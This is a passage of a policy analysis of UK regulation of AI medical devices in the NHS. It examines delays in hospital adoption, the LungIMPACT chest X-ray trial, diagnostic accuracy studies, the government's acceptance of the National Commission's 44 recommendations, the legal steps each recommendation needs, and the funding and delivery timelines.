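| IT | Staff often had to connect the software to a different imaging system at each trust | No |
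| Local approval | Each trust ran its own safety and data protection checks, and some committees met rarely | No, but a national rule on sharing approvals would |
| Staff | Clinicians had little time to spare, especially in winter | No |

Ramsay and colleagues did not estimate how many months each cause added. Whether regulation slows the use of AI also depends on what counts as regulation. Local approvals are regulation in a broad sense, since data protection law and NHS safety standards require hospitals to assess risks. But many trusts would not or could not process forms that differed from their own templates, and the law does not require a separate template for each trust. One trust got its approval faster by having its clinical safety officer go through the risks in a project meeting.

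The study also partly supports the trade associations. AI was new to policymakers, regulators and hospitals, so staff had little guidance on buying and installing it, which added to the uncertainty. Respondents to the call for evidence likewise blamed slow procurement and poor coordination between regulators.

The study is limited as evidence about approval because it leaves out the time suppliers spent getting approved before they bid, and any companies that gave up. Chest X-ray software is also fairly well established. Approval could still be the slowest step for a newer kind of product, such as a program that drafts full reports on any scan.

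### Did unclear rules hold back note-takers?

The government's example gives its argument only limited support. HSSIB noted rapid growth in note-taking software in August 2026, only days after the MHRA had clarified the rules, so much of that growth must have happened while the rules were still unclear. Das-Gupta and Begley were already helping four trusts in south-west London with what they describe as England's largest purchase and rollout of the software. Uncertainty about the rules may have put off other hospitals, but the number is unknown.

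Existing device law has not prevented rapid adoption elsewhere. The launch announcement said that every stroke unit in England was using AI to analyse brain scans, and that half of hospital trusts were "now deploying" AI through the diagnostic fund. The second figure matches the share of trusts with funding, but three months earlier only about 35% of acute trusts were using the fund's software.

The spread of note-takers also counts against the ai@cam argument that innovation depends on trustworthy institutions. Hospitals bought the software before its status was clear, and one in seven people in the King's College London poll had used a chatbot instead of contacting an NHS service. People evidently adopt convenient AI without much assurance, but trust may matter more when software makes clinical judgements. In the chest AI study, some senior clinicians worried about who would be accountable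 for a missed condition, and their training did not address this. Doctors with such doubts might not use the software, even after their hospital has spent a year installing it.

### What patients could lose by waiting

If an AI system diagnoses patients much better than doctors do, each month of delay in using it leaves more patients misdiagnosed. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) suggests that the number could be large. In a study published in *Science* in October, Microsoft's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. If the emergency result held in real hospitals, the AI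 would correctly diagnose 330 more patients in every 1,000 than physicians would.

Simulated cases leave out much of what happens in a hospital. Real patients may be confused or forget to mention a drug they take, and a doctor can notice that someone looks grey and is struggling to breathe. A generalist with a very hard case would normally ask a specialist. Published cases also tend to have a definite diagnosis, while many people who see a GP have something that clears up before anyone identifies it. A system that is excellent at finding rare diseases might send some of these people for tests they don't need.

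Professional bodies told the Commission that they were sceptical of accuracy measured only in controlled settings. Their scepticism is a good reason to test such a system on real patients rather than delay testing, and staged authorisation could allow a supervised test. The study does not show that British rules are keeping the system from patients, and the hospital delays described above would affect it too.

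### A faster step that did not speed up diagnosis

The fund shows that the NHS can pay for a benefit before anyone has demonstrated it. One of the chest software's main functions was to move suspicious scans to the front of the queue. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the LungIMPACT trial, which tested this at five English trusts on X-rays requested by GPs and other primary care staff.

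The software cut the median time for a radiologist to report on an X-ray from 47 hours to 34, according to *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer*, from the research centre at University College London Hospitals. But patients did not get a cancer diagnosis significantly sooner. Saving 13 hours makes no difference to a patient if the next free CT appointment is on the same day either way. Woznitza and colleagues concluded that hospitals should not use AI to reorder the queue for these X-rays.

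The trial also shows how much work AI can create. The software and the radiologists' reports disagreed on 28,261 X-rays, or 30% of the total. Experts reviewed these and found something that needed action in 6,750 of them. In routine use, a radiologist who spent two minutes on each disagreement would need about 940 hours to review them all, and about three-quarters of them would need no action.

Stricter device approval would probably not have prevented the disappointment. The software may have identified abnormal X-rays as its maker claimed, while the hospitals' other waiting times stayed the same. In 2023, the year the fund began, NICE, which does consider benefits to patients, called for more research on AI for chest X-rays.

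The government plans to spend another £20 million on bringing chest X-ray AI to every English trust by 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UK deepens AI adoption in healthcare with new NHS funding*. The article credits the technology with diagnosing or clearing more than four million patients faster. The trial gives reason to doubt that AI saves time where hospitals mainly use it to choose which X-rays are read first. The trial did not test whether AI helps radiologists find more cancers, a benefit that could still justify the money.

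LungIMPACT is an example of wasted effort more than of harm. The sepsis program that missed two-thirds of cases in Michigan is more worrying, because staff might have taken the lack of an alert as a sign that a patient did not have sepsis.

### How monitoring changes the cost of speed

An invented example shows how to compare the harms of delay and haste. Suppose a new program has an 80% chance of being good, in which case it would find one extra cancer a month at a hospital, and a 20% chance of being bad, in which case it would cause two extra missed cancers a month. A six-month study before use would show which it is.

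If the hospital skips the study, it gets six extra months of benefit from a good program. The average gain is 0.8 × 6 × 1 = 4.8 cancers found. A bad program causes missed cancers until someone notices the problem. If that takes *T* months, the average loss is 0.2 × 2 × *T* = 0.4*T* cancers missed. The gain and the loss are equal when *T* is 12.

| Time to notice a bad program | Average gain from skipping the study | Average loss | Better choice |
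|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4.8 | 0.4 | Start now |
| 12 months | 4.8 | 4.8 | No difference |
| 24 months | 4.8 | 9.6 | Do the study first |

In the earlier monitoring example, a single hospital would need about a year to notice this many extra misses, while 20 hospitals pooling their figures would need about a month. Good monitoring can therefore justify faster access, which supports the ai@cam view that regulation and innovation help each other. But if faster access comes first, the same calculation supports the critics, because the NHS would be in one of the lower rows of the table until the monitoring works.

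### Who would do the extra work, and who would pay

The Commission's recommendations would remove some tasks and add others. The table is based on accounts by the MHRA and HTN. Neither covers who would pay, so the last column lists who would probably bear most of the cost at first.

| Recommendation | Work it could remove | Work it could add | Likely payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New risk classes | Unnecessary checks on low-risk products | Outside checks on some products now in Class I | Manufacturers |
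| Staged authorisation | Some of the testing before first use | Close supervision and evidence gathering | Manufacturers and host hospitals |
| Changes approved in advance | Repeat assessments of updates | A detailed plan at the start | Manufacturers, who should save money overall |
| More performance reports | Little | Data collection and analysis | Manufacturers and hospitals |
| Readiness toolbox and clearer contracts | Duplicate reviews, if trusts share them | Self-assessment and negotiation | Hospitals and health departments |
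| Telling patients about AI | Little | Notices, records and staff time | Hospitals |
| Early contact with regulators | Wasted development work | Advice to companies | The MHRA, which could charge a fee |

Telling patients about the use of AI would be new work for some hospitals. Two of the networks in the chest AI study had no plans to tell patients that software would process their scans, and another would do so only if asked.

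The Commission's plan could speed up the approval of AI but slow its installation, because manufacturers would get most of the savings, especially on approval and updates, and hospitals would get much of the new work. Contracts, IT and staff time were already the main obstacles in the chest AI programme. The fund paid an average of about £320,000 per trust, but the work still took more time and resources than the networks had.

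techUK's proposal to reuse assessments would help to prevent this, but some local checks are worth repeating. A company's cybersecurity certificate is the same in Hull and Exeter, while the X-ray machines may differ. The hospital in Exeter could accept Hull's review of the company's documents and spend the time it saves on running the reader silently on its own patients' X-rays.

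## What the government accepted and when it is due

The Commission published its plan on 10 September 2026, and the government accepted all 44 recommendations 26 days later. The Regulatory Horizons Council had waited more than two years for a reply to its November 2022 report on AI devices.

The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) sets out ten priority areas for delivery and gives initial next steps for every recommendation. Three commitments have dates, according to the MHRA.

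| Due | Commitment | What would still remain |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices | A final version, and regulations to give change control plans legal force |
| 2027 | A consultation on which software is a medical device, and in which risk class | A decision, draft regulations and votes in Parliament |
| Spring 2027 | A roadmap with timelines and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations | The work itself |

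The December commitment covers only changes to devices. The spring deadline is for publishing the roadmap, and some of the changes in it may be years away. Press reports could give the impression that more is due sooner. For example, pharmaphorum's *UK backs all health AI proposals in commission report* (2026) mentions "a draft set of proposals" before the end of the year.

### What the government promised to do

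The government publicised commitments on eight subjects. The table compares them with what the Commission wanted.

| Subject | What the Commission wanted | What the government promised |
|---|---|---|
| Updates to devices | Clear ways to authorise changes in advance | Issue draft guidance |
| Definition and risk classes | A clearer definition and a new classification system | Consult |
| Staged authorisation | Introduce it | Explore it |
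| Monitoring | More regular performance reports and better information sharing | Test methods in AI Airlock and use the results in guidance and policy |
| Involving patients | A say in how the NHS uses AI | Work with partners to strengthen it |
| Redress | Bring health organisations together to make sure patients have access | Work with partners to improve access |
| Openness | A proportionate approach to telling patients about AI | Keep patients informed about AI in their care |
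| Fairness | Treat equity as part of safety and performance | Work with partners so that all communities share the benefits |

The first two promises are the easiest to check because the MHRA has to publish the documents by a set date. The promise to explore staged authorisation is much weaker, and a company planning a product around the supervised stage can't rely on it. Accepting the recommendations McDonald noticed also commits the government to little, because under them officials need only "consider" an action.

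In March 2025 HTN reported that the government had accepted all 15 of the Regulatory Horizons Council's recommendations, but according to the reply published by the MHRA, it accepted the first only "in principle". That recommendation was for a long-term funding commitment for the MHRA's work on AI devices. The headline terms of the 2026 acceptance include no such qualification, so the wording of the roadmap will matter more.

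### Which changes need new law

The MHRA can write guidance whenever it likes, but guidance only explains the law, and the agency can't change the 2002 Regulations by itself.

The Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021 lets the health secretary amend the 2002 Regulations on matters such as what a device must achieve before sale, who assesses it, and how its maker monitors it afterwards. The health secretary must first consult the public. For most changes, both Houses of Parliament must then approve the draft, which they cannot amend.

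The 2021 Act also limits how ministers can use this power. Their overriding objective must be to safeguard public health. They must consider the safety and availability of devices, and whether companies will see the UK as a good place to develop them. They can make a change that might affect safety only if they conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks. Staged authorisation would have to pass this test, because it would let hospitals use devices with less evidence than the law now requires. A cap on the number of host hospitals would make the test easier to pass.

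The table sorts the main recommendations by the legal step each probably needs. This is a judgement based on the 2002 Regulations and the 2021 Act.

| Legal step | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| None, because the MHRA can act by itself | Guidance on human factors, more sandboxes, a simpler Yellow Card scheme, early advice to developers, a public search for safety information |
| New regulations under the 2021 Act | A new definition and risk classes, staged authorisation, change control plans, compulsory performance reports |
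| New regulations, or an Act if ministers want to go further | Fines for manufacturers |
| Decisions by the NHS and the four health departments | The readiness toolbox, model contracts, staff training, telling patients about AI, redress |

The program that recommends doses of blood thinner shows the difference between the first two rows. The MHRA could publish guidance now urging its maker to get an outside check. But if the rules put the program in Class I, the maker could ignore the guidance and keep declaring conformity itself. Only new regulations could move the program to Class IIa.

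Ministers may need only regulations and guidance to fill in the details of the 2021 Act's penalty scheme. But they would probably need a new Act to fine hospitals for poor monitoring, or to give the MHRA control over AI that isn't a medical device, because the 2021 Act's powers concern devices. The Health Bill could provide these powers, since its impact assessment already covers changes to device licensing.

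Some of the recommendations for hospitals could become binding in England without a new Act. Ministers could amend the NHS Standard Contract, which covers hospitals but not GPs' core services, to include a duty to tell patients about AI. The Health and Social Care Act 2012 also lets them set information standards for the health service. NHS England's two clinical safety standards are information standards of this kind, so revised versions could include parts of the readiness toolbox.

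The MHRA promises a "coordinated, UK-wide approach to implementation". Ministers in London can't impose one on the devolved health services, so a hospital in Cardiff would have to use the toolbox only if the Welsh Government required it. Because Northern Ireland follows EU device law, a hospital in Glasgow could be trialling a new program with an L-plate authorisation but no CE mark while a hospital in Belfast could not use it.

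### How long new regulations could take

The surveillance rules that took effect in June 2025 are a discouraging precedent. The MHRA opened its consultation on them in September 2021, so the process took three years and nine months. At the same pace, new risk classes would take effect in October 2030 if the consultation opened in January 2027, and in September 2031 if it opened in December 2027. A general election must take place by August 2029, so a different government might have to complete the process.

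The 2021 consultation also covered risk classes for software. In June 2022 the government said it planned to move some software into higher classes. Four years later, most medical software is still in Class I, and the MHRA is about to consult on this again. Language models have changed the question since then, which is a fair reason for a new consultation, but the blood-thinner program raises the same problem as it did in 2021.

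Latham & Watkins expected the draft regulations on change control plans to take effect in June 2027, about six months after the guidance is due in December 2026. Those six months would give the Bristol company time to prepare a plan for its skin-cancer program.

Trade associations disagree with many other respondents about how much new law is needed. In its response to the call for evidence, ABHI (2026) said that existing device legislation "remains sufficient for AI at this point" and suggested improving how it works in practice without new legislation. Most industry respondents were less satisfied with the current rules. ABHI's members could still get much of what they want, such as clearer guidance and early advice, well before Parliament votes on stricter rules.

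### What money the government has promised

The only new money in the MHRA's October announcement is three more years of funding for AI Airlock, of an unstated amount. The announcement includes no specific funding for hospitals to monitor AI, for the toolbox, or for the extra staff the MHRA would need to run a new route to market.

Funding for the NHS as a whole is much larger. Medical Device Network's *MHRA establishes commission to advance AI deployment across the NHS* describes a £29 billion increase in health funding that the government announced in June 2025, including about £10 billion for technology. But that was three months before the Commission existed, and hospitals also need the money for things like electronic records and replacing old computers. The government has been more specific about buying AI than about checking it. For example, it plans to spend £20 million on chest X-ray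 software.

Checking AI might cost little compared with £10 billion. The rough estimate is that England's acute trusts would need 90 full-time clinicians. If each cost the NHS £150,000 a year, including pension and other employment costs, the total would be about £13.5 million a year. That leaves out data systems, GP practices and the other three nations. The shortage of radiologists could make it harder to find the clinicians than to pay them.

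The MHRA's budget may be a tighter limit. In its 2025 reply to the Regulatory Horizons Council, the government expected the agency to build its AI expertise within existing resources. A techUK member warned the MHRA in February 2026 that overly restrictive reforms might not work unless the agency had the capacity to handle an influx of AI products. New risk classes would add to that influx. Regulations under the 2021 Act could let the MHRA charge companies higher fees, though small firms would find these harder to pay.

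### Reactions to the response

People who had helped write the recommendations praised the response most warmly. Denniston was "delighted" and said the government had listened to the Commission and to the more than 12,000 people who contributed (Healthcare Today, *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full*, 2026).

Hughes, his deputy, welcomed the commitment to "clear routes to redress when things go wrong" (Robinson, 2026, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*). The government itself promises, more narrowly, better access to redress "where standards of care fall below expectations", which leaves the same gap as the Commission's wording.

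Lawrence Tallon said the government was setting out "a clear plan and oversight structure". Until the roadmap is published, outsiders can't tell who would be accountable for, for example, a delay to the toolbox.

The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) was also positive. Its chief executive, Matt Westmore, promised to help keep the rules on products and on research "clear, proportionate and connected". Hospitals that pool their monitoring data would benefit if the authority used this work to decide when monitoring counts as research.

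### Delivery since October

The MHRA acted first on the parts it controls, opening applications for the third phase of AI Airlock on the day of the response and holding a webinar for applicants on 22 October. In this phase, a few developers will test ways to monitor their devices. The legal duties of every other manufacturer stay the same, so pharmaphorum overstated the phase's effect when it wrote that it would "immediately implement" the recommendations.

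In October the agency also adopted a strategy to 2030, according to RAPS's *MHRA announces strategy to streamline regulation in the AI era*. The government press release *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026) lists the parts that concern devices, including a new framework for medical AI, an MHRA Centre for AI and Digital Health, better data on devices and their traceability, and wider recognition of approvals by trusted foreign regulators such as the FDA.

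Better traceability would support both monitoring and staged authorisation. Wider recognition of foreign approvals could weaken the supervised stage, because companies with FDA-approved devices might be able to skip it, like those with CE-marked devices.

The strategy aims for the MHRA to deliver "a global standard" of regulation for AI and medical technology by 2030. That target leaves little time to spare if the new risk classes take as long as the surveillance rules did.

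The same press release mentions partnerships with NHS London and Manchester University NHS Foundation Trust. Jessica Paulsen, the MHRA's deputy director for AI and software, was due to tell American companies about the agency's approach on 20 October, and said that the UK was "moving from policy into practice". The first deadline for doing so is 31 December, when draft guidance on changes to devices is due. The MHRA had not published it by 5 December.
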